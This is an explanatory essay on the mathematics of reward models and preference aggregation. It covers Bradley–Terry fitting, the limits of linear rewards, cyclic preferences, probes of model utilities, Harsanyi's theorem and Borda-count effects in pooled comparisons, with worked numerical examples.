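Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a driving example whose features included whether the car had just hit another one and whether it was in the middle lane. If the reward is a weighted sum of such features, a driver's average reward depends only on the weights and the driver's average features. Suppose a human driver never has a collision and spends 60% of the time in the middle lane. A program that matches both figures earns the same average reward as the human, whatever the weights are. So the program can learn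 to drive about as well as the human without anyone finding out how the human weighs safety against lane position.

This works only if the features cover everything the driver cares about. If the driver also keeps away from pedestrians and no feature covers this, a program could match every feature and still drive worse than the driver. Popović and others later kept the hand-picked features but fitted a nonlinear function of them, which helps when nobody knows a set of features in which the reward is linear.

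Reward models for chatbots learn their features instead. Developers start with a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single score. *CRISP* (2026), which trained reward models to judge cultural propriety, gives a typical formula:

r = w · h + b

Here h is the list of features that the network computes at the end of the response, w is the list of their weights, b is a constant, and the dot stands for the weighted sum. Training adjusts the whole network as well as w and b, so it changes the features along with their weights. Many reward models based on Llama, Mistral and Gemma have the same form, except that they rescale h first (documentation of the software library *reward-lens*, 2026).

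### One training step

The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives the loss, the number that training reduces, from Bradley and Terry's model. For one pair it is:

loss = −ln( 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)) )

Here r₁ is the score of the preferred response and r₂ is the score of the other. The expression inside the logarithm is the predicted probability of the person's choice, so the loss is large when the reward model assigns a high probability to the response the person didn't choose.

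Suppose response A has features (2, 0), response B has features (1, 1), and both weights start at 0. A person prefers A.

1. Both responses score 0, so the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69.
2. A's features minus B's are (1, −1). Training moves the weights in this direction by a chosen step size, say 0.4, times the gap between the prediction and 100%, which is 0.5. The weights become 0.2 and −0.2.
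3. A now scores 0.4 and B scores 0. The predicted probability rises to 60% and the loss falls to 0.51.
4. A second step on the same pair moves the weights less, to 0.36 and −0.36, because the prediction is already closer. The predicted probability rises to 67%.

If everyone prefers A, widening the gap between the scores always lowers the loss, so the loss never reaches a minimum. If three people in four prefer A, the loss is lowest when the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10, which gives a 75% predicted probability that a person prefers A.

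The loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a response that scores 2 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility. It recommends judging a reward model by its predictions on held-out pairs and by the behaviour it produces in training.

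### Why "linear" says little about the world

A reward that is linear in learned features may not be linear in qualities a person would recognise. Suppose one feature equals accuracy times clarity. A reward model that uses only this feature is linear in its features, but its score isn't a sum of separate scores for accuracy and clarity.

Every reward function is linear in some set of features, because one of the features could be the reward itself. Calling a reward linear is therefore uninformative until someone specifies the features.

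The boundary between the features and the weighted sum is also partly arbitrary. *BaseReward* (2025) compared designs for the final part of a reward model that handles both text and images. A single linear layer gave the worst results, and two layers with a nonlinear step between them gave the best. But the last layer of the best design also takes a weighted sum, just of different features. The result suggests that the language model's own final features weren't the best ones to add up, but it doesn't show that a weighted sum is the wrong form.

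### What fixed features rule out

Once training ends, the features of each response are fixed, so the weighted sum can produce only some rankings. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example in which three responses have the values 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature. A positive weight ranks them 2, 1, 0, and a negative weight reverses the order. The weighted sum cannot produce the other four possible rankings, including the two that put the middle response first. If the feature is length, no weight can represent a preference for medium-length answers.

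Adding the square of the length as a second feature solves this. The responses then have features (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4). Weights of 2.2 and −1 give them scores of 0, 1.2 and 0.4, so the middle response now ranks first.

With two features, each response can be plotted as a point, and a weighted sum can produce any ranking of three responses unless their points lie on a straight line. With four responses, some rankings are always impossible. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, its score is a weighted average of theirs, so it can't come first. If the points instead form a four-sided figure with crossing diagonals, the two responses on one diagonal can't both score higher than the two on the other, because the score at the crossing point must lie between the scores at the ends of each diagonal.

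When the responses outnumber the features by more than one, weighted sums of the features can't represent every ranking. With two features, they can represent at most 12 of the 24 rankings of four responses, and at most 90 of the 3.6 million rankings of ten responses.

A modern reward model may have thousands of features, so it can usually produce any ranking of a handful of responses to one prompt. But the same weights apply to every prompt, and with 80,000 training comparisons and a few thousand features, there are patterns of answers that no weights can match. Training the network can change the features to fit the comparisons in the data, but the model has to score new responses using the features it learned.

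Nasipuri and colleagues propose adding a separate correction to each response's score and keeping the total as small as possible. In the example with one feature, a weight of 1 and a correction of 1.001 for the middle response give scores of 0, 2.001 and 2. The size of the corrections shows how far the preferences are from linear. But a new response has no correction, so the reward model must score it with the weighted sum alone. They therefore developed a method that fits the weights with a penalty for comparisons the weighted sum gets wrong. On a dataset from real annotators, the resulting weights contradicted unanimous or majority preferences 16% less often than weights from the usual loss.

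### Coarse features and cyclic comparisons

Better features can't remove every error. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, compare a reward model's loss with the lowest loss possible for someone who knew the true choice rates. They prove that the difference is the sum of embedding loss, which arises when the features are too coarse to tell responses apart, and agreement cost, which arises when no set of scores fits the choice rates that remain.

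In one example, two-thirds of people prefer response 1 to response 2, two-thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two-thirds prefer 3 to 1. Such a cycle can arise when people disagree, even if each person's ranking is consistent. Responses 1, 2 and 3 have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), respectively.

A reward model that uses only the first feature must give responses 1 and 3 the same score, so it predicts an even split between them. Response 2 beats response 3 two-thirds of the time and response 1 one-third of the time, so it also appears to split evenly with the two combined. The model therefore loses both the cycle and the information about who prefers what.

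If the reward model uses both features, it can tell all three responses apart. To predict a rate of two-thirds, one response must score ln 2, or about 0.69, more than the other. The scores would therefore have to satisfy:

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + (r₃ − r₁) = 0.69 + 0.69 + 0.69 = 2.08

But the left side is always 0, because each score appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The best compromise gives all three responses the same score. The table shows the average extra loss for each pair of different responses.

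| Features used | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The finer features change the source of the error without reducing it.

Agreement cost can also arise without a cycle, because scores that rank the responses correctly may still predict the wrong choice rates.

Dong and colleagues also measured both errors on joke ratings, sushi rankings and comparisons of chatbot dialogues. As they used more features, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and their sum was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

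A reward model with finer features can still give the same score to responses that coarser features would have merged, so its best possible fit can't be worse. Where the total error rose with finer features, the cause was probably limited data or an imperfect fit, so the rise isn't a strong reason to prefer coarse features. However, a larger network may not help once most of the remaining error comes from preference cycles.

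Dong and colleagues also proved that training features and scores together isn't guaranteed to find the best balance between the two errors. Their proof concerns repeated rounds in which high-scoring responses become more common in the data. This process can settle only when all remaining responses have the same score. The proof doesn't cover a single fit to a fixed set of comparisons.

### Scoring pairs instead of responses

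One way to represent cyclic preferences is to train a network that reads two responses together and predicts which one people prefer. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two drawbacks of this approach. The prediction can depend on which response comes first, even after training on pairs in shuffled order. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the number of responses, so comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 4,950 comparisons, whereas scoring each response on its own takes 100 scores.

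An alternative, the general preference model, processes each response once and represents it as a list of numbers. In the simplest version, this list is a position on a circle. A response beats any other that lies less than half a turn ahead of it, and the log odds of winning are proportional to the sine of the angle between them. Three responses at 0, 120 and 240 degrees therefore form a cycle, each beating the next.

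On comparisons that the researchers arranged into cycles, the general preference model was right 100% of the time, while Bradley–Terry reward models were right 50% to 63%. A single score can't do much better, because it always contradicts at least one comparison in a cycle. The experiment shows that the general preference model can represent cycles, but not that cycles are common in people's preferences.

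The circle makes it harder to represent a clear winner. No position on it beats all three responses in the cycle, because they would all have to lie within the half-turn ahead. More circles help, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that for any fixed number of them, there is some cycle that leaves no room for a response that beats every member. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score:

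log odds of i over j = (rᵢ − rⱼ) + cyclic part

A response with a high enough score can beat every member of a cycle. The table compares the accuracy of each model's best version on two reward model benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Base model | Bradley–Terry | General preference model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Gemma 2B | 74.9% | 82.3% | — |
| RewardBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 90.6% | 91.9% | — |
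| RewardBench 2 | Gemma 2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

Apart from the first row, the gains over Bradley–Terry are less than 2 percentage points. They may also have little to do with cycles, because these benchmarks mostly test whether a model prefers a designated good response to bad ones, and a single score per response can represent that preference perfectly. The gains may instead come from the extra numbers making the model more flexible. Huang and colleagues found that the cyclic part of their model probably captured some ordinary ranking information too.

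A model of pairs also doesn't give each answer the single score that most training methods maximise. Developers can instead train a chatbot to win comparisons against another chatbot, often an earlier version of itself. If three answers form a cycle in which each beats the next two-thirds of the time, a chatbot that always gives the same answer loses two-thirds of its comparisons with the answer that beats it. A chatbot that gives each answer a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any of them, so the best strategy is to choose among the three at random.

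Training with the general preference model also made chatbots wordier. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B in four ways, each once with the general preference model and once with a Bradley–Terry model. In all four comparisons, the chatbot trained with the general preference model had the higher win rate after the last round, but the one trained with Bradley–Terry did better when the evaluation corrected for length. In one case, answers were 65% longer with the general preference model.

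The hybrid model has a better result. Huang and colleagues used it to train Gemma 2 9B, which then won 52.2% of comparisons after correction for length, compared with 48.8% after training with a Bradley–Terry model. However, the training algorithm also differed, so the preference model may not account for the whole difference. An AI judge decided the comparisons in both studies.

For most purposes, this evidence is too weak to justify abandoning a single score. Developers who suspect cycles can first collect repeated comparisons of the same three responses, A, B and C, and check whether the log odds of preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A add up to zero, allowing for noise.

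### Reading utilities from a language model's activations

A weighted sum of internal features can also describe a language model's own choices. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to complete. They fitted a utility to each task, following *Utility Engineering*. They then trained a linear probe to predict each task's utility. The probe takes a weighted sum of the activations (the numbers inside the network) that the language model produced when it read that task alone.

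A probe has the same form as the last layer of a reward model, but training it leaves the language model unchanged. If the probe predicts accurately, the language model's features already contain information about its choices. The table shows the correlation between the probe's predictions and utilities fitted to separate choices, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | New tasks | Tasks on topics left out of training |
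|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

A probe could predict a language model's choices just by recognising a task's topic, since a model that likes mathematics will choose most mathematical tasks. The results on topics left out of training make this explanation less likely. It is also less likely because probes on a separate network that only encodes text did worse than probes on the language models.

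Predictions with these correlations still contain many errors. In an earlier report from the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a probe on Gemma had a correlation of 0.86 but predicted the preferred task in only 77% of pairs.

To test whether the weights reflect something that affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added them to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracted them from its activations for the other. At the strongest setting, Gemma chose the first task about 99% of the time, compared with about 1% when the signs were reversed. Random directions had no effect. This is strong evidence that the probe found a direction that can control Gemma's choices, but the same method had no comparable effect on Qwen. Several unrelated sets of weights also predicted the utilities, so the probe's weights aren't unique.

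### One utility function or several

The probe's readings change with the persona, the character a language model adopts. Under its default persona, Gemma's activations for harmful responses scored 4.52 lower on average than those for harmless responses on the same topics. When a prompt told Gemma to act as an evil character, the harmful responses scored 1.15 higher than the harmless ones. The weights were the same both times, so the change came from the activations. With Qwen, the evil persona narrowed the gap but didn't reverse it.

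The utilities derived from the evil persona's choices had a correlation of −0.15 with those of the default persona. If the probe had learned only what the default persona likes, its predictions should have had a similar correlation with the evil persona's utilities, but the correlation was 0.24. Gemma's personas therefore seem to share some of the features that represent preferences, though the correlation is too weak for reliable predictions. In Qwen, probes didn't transfer at all between the default persona and a version trained to be sadistic.

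A single ranking of tasks therefore can't describe Gemma's preferences under every persona. A single utility function could do so if each option included the persona, so that "write a threatening letter as the default assistant" and "write a threatening letter as the evil character" had separate utilities. This resembles adding a record of past coffee to the robot's state, and it has a similar drawback. Researchers have to collect choices under each persona, or show that utilities measured under one predict choices under another.

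Even with a fixed prompt, a model's choices may not fit a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of rankings to language models' choices and found that the mixtures differed by subject. Gemma 4 31B's choices fitted a single ranking for moral dilemmas but the equivalent of about three for jokes. DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices fitted the equivalent of nearly five rankings for moral dilemmas and fewer than two for jokes, though the estimate for jokes is unreliable. A probe that predicts one average utility for each task can't detect such a mixture, because its prediction is the same whichever ranking produces the next answer.

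## Combining many people's preferences into one linear function

A reward model usually has to represent the preferences of many people. When those people disagree, a developer who fits a single score to all their comparisons also determines how much each person's preferences count, often unintentionally. Economists studied how to combine preferences long before reward models existed, and one of their theorems gives conditions under which the combined utility function must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

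### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about a planner, such as a government or a company, that ranks lotteries affecting several people. Suppose each person and the planner satisfy the expected-utility axioms, and the planner is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone affected is. Then the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the people's utilities, plus an arbitrary constant.

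*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the proof with an example about two people and fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so a banana has a utility of 1 for each of them and a coconut 0. Suppose an apple has a utility of 0.6 for Ann, and a strawberry has a utility of 0.7 for Bob. A planner assigns a utility of 1 to both getting bananas, 0 to both getting coconuts, 0.4 to Ann getting a banana and Bob a coconut, and 0.6 to Ann getting a coconut and Bob a banana. The aim is to find the planner's utility for giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

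1. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 60% chance of a banana, with a coconut otherwise. If Bob gets a coconut either way, he is indifferent too, so the planner must be. An apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob is therefore worth 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.
2. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob is worth 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.
3. Now compare two coin flips. One gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, or gives both of them coconuts. The other gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, or Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each person has the same chance of each fruit in both flips, so both people are indifferent, and the planner must be too.
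4. The second flip is worth half of 0.24 + 0.42. The first is worth half the utility of the apple and the strawberry together, since two coconuts are worth 0. That utility must therefore be 0.66.

The planner's utility is 0.4 times Ann's plus 0.6 times Bob's. Step 3 applies the coin-flip test for additive attributes to people. An agent can fail that test without being irrational when the attributes are accuracy and clarity, but a planner that failed it for people would prefer one lottery to another even though everyone affected was indifferent between them.

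The proof assumes that any fruit for Ann can be combined with any fruit for Bob. A version of the theorem holds without this assumption, but more than one set of weights may then fit. The indifference condition allows zero or negative weights, and with a negative weight for Bob, the planner could count his gains as losses. For every weight to be positive, the planner must also prefer any lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody.

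### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not require Ann's weight to be 0.4. If we doubled all of Ann's utilities and halved her weight, the planner would rank everything as before, so "equal weights" has no meaning until we decide how to compare one person's scale with another's.

Suppose we can compare how well off two people are, and the planner doesn't care which of them is better off. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that the planner must use the same function from well-being to utility for everyone and add up the results. But Amartya Sen pointed out that this function need not be a straight line. If utility is the square root of well-being, two people with 5 units each have a total utility of 4.47, while one person with 10 units and another with none have a total of 3.16. The planner prefers the equal distribution, although total well-being is the same. So the theorem supports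 adding up utilities, which is the same as adding up well-being only if everyone ought to be risk-neutral about their own well-being.

Disagreement about facts causes a separate problem. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that the theorem holds when everyone accepts the same probabilities, but doesn't extend to cases where beliefs may differ. Suppose Ann is 90% sure that a new drug works, and Bob is 90% sure that it doesn't. They consider a bet in which the winner gains 5 units of utility and the loser loses 8. Each expects to gain 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 8 = 3.7, so both want to bet. Yet their total utility falls by 3 whether or not the drug works. A planner that gives them equal weights must either overrule them both or approve a bet that is sure to lower the total. People who compare chatbot answers often disagree about facts as well as values, so even a unanimous preference among them can rest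 on beliefs that can't all be true.

*A fungibility theorem* gives a related result without assuming that the planner satisfies the expected-utility axioms. The planner can choose a policy, or pick one at random, and wants one where doing better on any goal would mean doing worse on another. Any such policy maximises some weighted sum of the goals. But the weights can change when the available policies change, as readers of the post objected.

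Suppose Ann and Bob always choose the option with the highest product of their utilities, a common rule for bargaining. If they can split 10 units of utility in any way, they choose 5 each, which a weighted sum of their utilities selects only if the weights are equal. Now suppose Ann gets 20 units if Bob gets none, and each unit he gets reduces hers by 4. They choose 10 for Ann and 2.5 for Bob, which a weighted sum selects only if Bob's weight is four times Ann's. No single linear function of their utilities predicts both choices, even though a different one fits each.

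### Tossing a coin for an indivisible good

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) objected to the assumption that a planner must satisfy independence. Suppose a planner has one indivisible good, such as a hospital bed, which Ann and Bob need equally. If the planner is indifferent between giving it to Ann and giving it to Bob, independence implies that the planner is also indifferent between either option and tossing a coin. Many people think the coin is better because it gives both a fair chance. An AI system that allocated beds by total utility could resolve every such tie in Ann's favour without lowering the total.

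Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, replace independence with two other conditions. If the planner is indifferent between two lotteries, mixing them one-third to two-thirds must be as good as mixing them two-thirds to one-third. And if some people prefer the first lottery while others prefer the second, an even mix must be better than either. Together with the Pareto and continuity conditions, these imply that the planner's ranking follows a quadratic function of people's expected utilities, which can include products of two people's utilities. One example is:

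W = u(Ann) + u(Bob) + u(Ann) × u(Bob)

| Policy | Ann's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Sum | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the bed to Ann | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Give the bed to Bob | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Give Ann a 75% chance and Bob a 25% chance | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.19 |

Harsanyi replied that the axioms describe rational choice and apply to decisions for society as much as to personal ones. He also argued that if artificial lotteries had moral value, they would justify policies that hardly anyone would accept. Epstein and Segal consider these arguments cogent but still defend the preference for a coin toss. Harsanyi thought anyone who finds a sum of utilities too unequal should give up the condition that ties the planner to people's own preferences, rather than the axioms of rationality. He thought the drawback would be that equality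 often took priority over humanitarian concerns.

A planner using the formula for W would rather toss a coin for a damaged bed worth 0.9 than give either person an intact one, because the toss gives a W of 0.45 + 0.45 + 0.2025, or about 1.10. The winner would be worse off than if the planner had given them the intact bed. If Ann won, a planner that reapplied the formula would want to toss again.

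A planner can avoid repeated tosses by treating the first one as binding, but its choice then depends on that toss as well as on who gets the bed. If the outcome includes how the bed was allocated, tossing the coin can also have the highest total utility, because "Ann wins a fair draw" and "Ann gets the bed without a draw" can have different utilities. Diamond's case is therefore strong evidence against adding up utilities that depend only on who gets what, and weaker evidence against sums in general.

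### Why pooled comparisons follow the Borda count

Harsanyi's planner knows everyone's utilities. A company that trains a chatbot usually has only comparisons between responses, which show the order of a person's preferences but not how strong they are. Companies typically pool these comparisons and fit one Bradley–Terry model to them.

Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A > B > C, and the other 40% rank them B > C > A. A would win a majority vote against either B or C. The table compares people's choices with the best Bradley–Terry fit to data with the same number of comparisons for each pair.

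| Comparison | Share of people | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, so a chatbot trained to maximise the score would give response B. The scores must rank the responses by their total wins, because at the best fit each response's total predicted wins must equal its total actual wins, and a response with a higher score has more predicted wins in total. A wins 0.6 of its comparisons with B and 0.6 of those with C, a total of 1.2. B's total is 0.4 + 1, or 1.4, and C's is 0.4.

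These totals match those in the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method that gives each response a point for every response a voter ranks below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count when the model can give each response any score.

B's win depends on C, which nobody ranks first. Without C in the data, A would have the higher score, because 60% of people prefer A to B. The result also depends on how often each pair appears. If people compare A with B exactly twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs, A and B tie. If they compare A with B more often than that, A comes first. A company can therefore change which response its chatbot prefers by changing which pairs it shows people, even if nobody's preferences change.

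B may be the right answer, since it is nobody's last choice, while A is the last choice of 40% of people. The rankings don't contain enough information to determine which response has the higher total utility. The table shows two cases that fit the same rankings. In the first, everyone's utility scale runs from 0 to 1.

| Case | Utilities for the 60% (A, B, C) | Utilities for the 40% (A, B, C) | Average for A | Average for B |
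|---|---|---|---|---|
| The majority hardly minds B | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| The minority hardly minds A | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.8, 1, 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

The Borda count is a sum of utilities only if we assume that each person's utilities are evenly spaced, such as 1, 0.5 and 0. So a Bradley–Terry fit to pooled comparisons ranks the options as a Harsanyi-style planner would after guessing everyone's utilities from their rankings in this way.

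### When a linear reward overrules everyone

If each response can be given any score, a response that everyone prefers to another gets the higher fitted score. The preferred response wins at least as often as the other against every third response, and it always beats the other, so it has more wins in total. This can fail when the scores must be weighted sums of features.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, call this setting linear social choice. Each response has a fixed list of features, each person ranks responses by a weighted sum of those features, and the combined ranking must also come from a weighted sum. They ask for two properties:

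- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one response to another, the combined ranking does too.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority's verdicts on all pairs form a ranking, and some weights can produce it, the combined ranking is that one.

They prove that fitting a linear reward can violate both, whether the loss is Bradley–Terry or any other in a broad class of convex functions. With a convex loss, each further step in the wrong direction adds at least as much to the loss as the step before. Almost every loss that developers use to fit rewards is convex, because convexity makes the best fit easier to find.

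A smaller version of their example has four responses, with length and sourcing measured relative to response Y. For 60% of people, utility is length plus four times sourcing. The other 40% care only about brevity, so their utility is minus length.

| Response | Length | Sourcing | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.502 |
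| X | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.315 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

Everyone prefers Z to Y because Z is slightly shorter and slightly better sourced. But the best Bradley–Terry fit ranks Y above Z, because it gives length a weight of about 0.19 and sourcing a weight of about 0.13. The fit also violates majority consistency, since a weight of 1 on length and 4 on sourcing would produce the majority's ranking of W, X, Z, Y.

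The two groups disagree about every pair except Y and Z. Their disagreement keeps the weights small, because large weights would make confident predictions that are wrong for one group or the other. With small weights, improving the fit on some comparisons worsens it on others, and W and Y differ 200 times as much as Z and Y do. Ranking Z and Y correctly would require a weight on sourcing more than twice the weight on length. That would worsen the predictions for the larger differences and barely improve the prediction for the smallest one.

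An error of 0.001 on two nearly identical responses would hardly matter in training, but the same weights can make larger errors on new responses. A response with a length of −1 and a sourcing score of 0.5 differs from Y in the same direction as Z but by 100 times as much. Everyone clearly prefers it to Y, yet its reward is 0.12 lower. Including larger differences in the data can correct the weights. If Z differed from Y by ten times as much as in the table, the fit would rank the two correctly.

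### A voting rule for linear rewards

One way to respect majorities is to train on the majority's verdict for each pair and ignore how large the majority was. Ge and colleagues prove that this achieves majority consistency but can violate Pareto optimality, as can every linear rule that uses only majority verdicts. Sometimes no weights can produce the majority's ranking, even though weights exist for each person's ranking. The rule must then reverse at least one verdict, and because it treats a verdict backed by 51% of people the same as a unanimous one, it may reverse a unanimous one.

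Their alternative is called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It works as follows:

1. Give each response a Copeland score, which is the number of other responses that a majority ranks below it.
2. Rule out all weights that contradict a unanimous preference.
3. Of the responses that the remaining weights can put first, choose the one with the highest Copeland score.
4. Keep only the weights that put this response first, and fill second place and every later place in the same way.

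In the example, the Copeland scores are 3 for W, 2 for X, 1 for Z and 0 for Y. Weights of 1 and 4 produce this order, so the rule returns it. In the earlier example with three responses, the rule ranks A first instead of B, if the features allow it.

The method always finds a ranking if each person's own ranking is linear, because any one person's weights agree with every unanimous preference. It also always ranks a response first if a majority does, and the winner stays first if someone moves it up their ranking.

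If people's rankings aren't linear, the rule may not produce a result, for example when everyone prefers medium-length responses and length is the only feature. The rule also requires knowing which response the majority prefers in each pair and which preferences are unanimous. A company would have to estimate both, because each person usually compares only a few pairs. Finally, the rule determines only the order of responses, while training a chatbot on average reward also depends on how far apart their scores are.

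### Richer rewards and balanced data

Using a more flexible function than a weighted sum does not guarantee that it will respect even unanimous preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that polynomials of any fixed degree can violate both unanimous and majority preferences, and that small neural networks with one hidden layer and a limit on the size of their weights can violate unanimous ones.

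In their polynomial example, two-thirds of people care only about one feature and one-third only about another, and everyone wants more of the feature they care about. Across nearly all the responses, any increase in the majority's feature comes with a decrease twice as large in the other. The reward function that best fits these responses is minus the sum of the two features. One further response has slightly more of both features than another, so everyone prefers it, but the reward model gives it the lower score. With quadratic rewards, eight responses are enough to construct such a case.

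For any fixed polynomial degree, Hollender and Kraiczy can add enough responses to use up the function's flexibility. They suspect the same holds for deeper networks and the transformers behind modern chatbots, but haven't proved it. Their theorems show that violations are possible, but not how often they occur in practice.

Changing the data works better. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each comparison as an arrow from one response's features to the other's. Its direction determines who prefers which response, and its length affects how much the comparison counts in the fit. They prove that if the arrows all have the same length and point equally in all directions, the fitted linear reward respects every unanimous preference, including those about responses outside the training data.

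The proof also treats weights as arrows. With perfectly balanced data, the reward fits a person's comparisons better when its arrow points closer to the direction of that person's arrow. If the reward contradicted a unanimous preference, some turn of its arrow would bring it closer to everyone's at once and improve the fit for each person. So the best-fitting reward can't contradict a unanimous preference.

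Developers can give all comparisons the same length by rescaling the differences between features before computing the loss. Balancing the directions is harder and may require reweighting the data or collecting more. Balancing the directions without also equalizing the lengths doesn't guarantee that the linear function will respect unanimity. Real data are also finite, and Hollender and Kraiczy don't yet know how many comparisons would be enough.

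Balanced data still don't guarantee majority consistency, but this may not matter much. If 51% of people have one set of weights and 49% have another, majority consistency requires the reward to follow the first group completely. If two people in a hundred change sides, it must switch to the second. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that in many applications a compromise between the groups would be better.

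Unanimity can matter even though a large group of people rarely agrees on anything, because the "voters" can also be principles. Some companies train chatbots on judgments about which response is more helpful, more honest or less harmful. With only three principles, unanimous verdicts should be common, and it would be hard to defend a reward model that gave a higher score to a response that was worse on all three.

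### Measuring how far a population is from linear

These guarantees assume that each person's preferences are linear in the features. Nasipuri and colleagues (October 2026) don't assume this. They look for the smallest total correction to individual scores, called slack, that makes the scores respect every unanimous preference and, if there are no cycles, every majority verdict. They drop enough majority verdicts to break any cycles, but never a unanimous preference.

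If the total slack is zero, a weighted sum can satisfy all these preferences. A positive total is harder to interpret because the method requires a minimum gap between the scores of any two responses it has to rank. If that gap is too large for the scale of the features, the total is positive even when some weights would rank the responses correctly.

Nasipuri and colleagues tested the method on data in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic for public debate. They used 500 topics at a time and described each statement by 768 features. The table shows how often the weights without slack contradicted the groups' preferences.

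| Preferences contradicted | Bradley–Terry | Method with slack |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Majority but not unanimous | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| All | 17.51% | 1.39% |

The overall rate of contradictions fell by 16.12 percentage points, a drop of more than 90%. This shows that a weighted sum can come close to these groups' verdicts, and that much of the conflict under Bradley–Terry came from how the weights were fitted.

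But the comparison favours the new method, which penalises these contradictions directly, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss is designed to predict individual choices. Nasipuri and colleagues also counted the contradictions on the same preferences they used to fit the weights. With 768 weights for 500 topics, the method may have partly overfitted to those preferences, so the low contradiction rate is no evidence that the weights would match people's preferences about new statements.

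## Applying a fitted utility to new and complex options

A weighted sum gives a score to any option, even one unlike anything in the data. The score is a reliable prediction only if the data were enough to determine the weights and the agent treats the new option the way it treated the old ones. A good fit on the tested options doesn't establish either condition.

### Weights that the data leave open

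Suppose a company trains a reward model on answers with two features, detail and length, and in every training answer the length is twice the detail. Weights of 1 on detail and 1 on length give an answer with detail d a score of d + 2d = 3d. Weights of 3 and 0 also give it 3d. Both sets of weights fit the training comparisons equally well, but they give different scores to a long answer with little detail.

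| Answer | Weights 1 and 1 | Weights 3 and 0 | Weights 0.6 and 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail 1, length 10 | 11 | 3 | 12.6 |
| Detail 2, length 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Any weights fit equally well if the weight on detail plus twice the weight on length equals 3. The long answer wins if the weight on length is above 0.375 and loses if it is below. More training answers of the same kind wouldn't narrow down the weights, and held-out pairs wouldn't reveal the problem because they follow the same pattern.

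The weights then depend on the training procedure. If both start at 0 and each training step moves them in the direction of the difference between two answers' features, the weight on length rises twice as fast as the weight on detail. Training ends with a weight of 0.6 on detail and 1.2 on length, as shown in the last column of the table. The reward model therefore gives much higher scores to longer answers, although the data contain no evidence that anyone values length.

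A few comparisons between answers with the same detail and different lengths would solve this. In a reward model with thousands of learned features, however, nobody knows which combinations the training data never varied. One way to look for them is to train several reward models on the same data and see where they disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) did this with ten reward models. On each of four sets of prompts, the variance of the ten scores for the same response averaged more than 4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 points. Part of that spread is harmless, because only differences between scores from the same model matter. But the models also disagreed about how much higher the preferred response should score than the other one.

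Agreement between reward models is less informative than disagreement. For example, ten linear models whose weights started at 0 would all end up with weights of 0.6 and 1.2, and all would overrate the long answer.

### Reward models on unfamiliar responses

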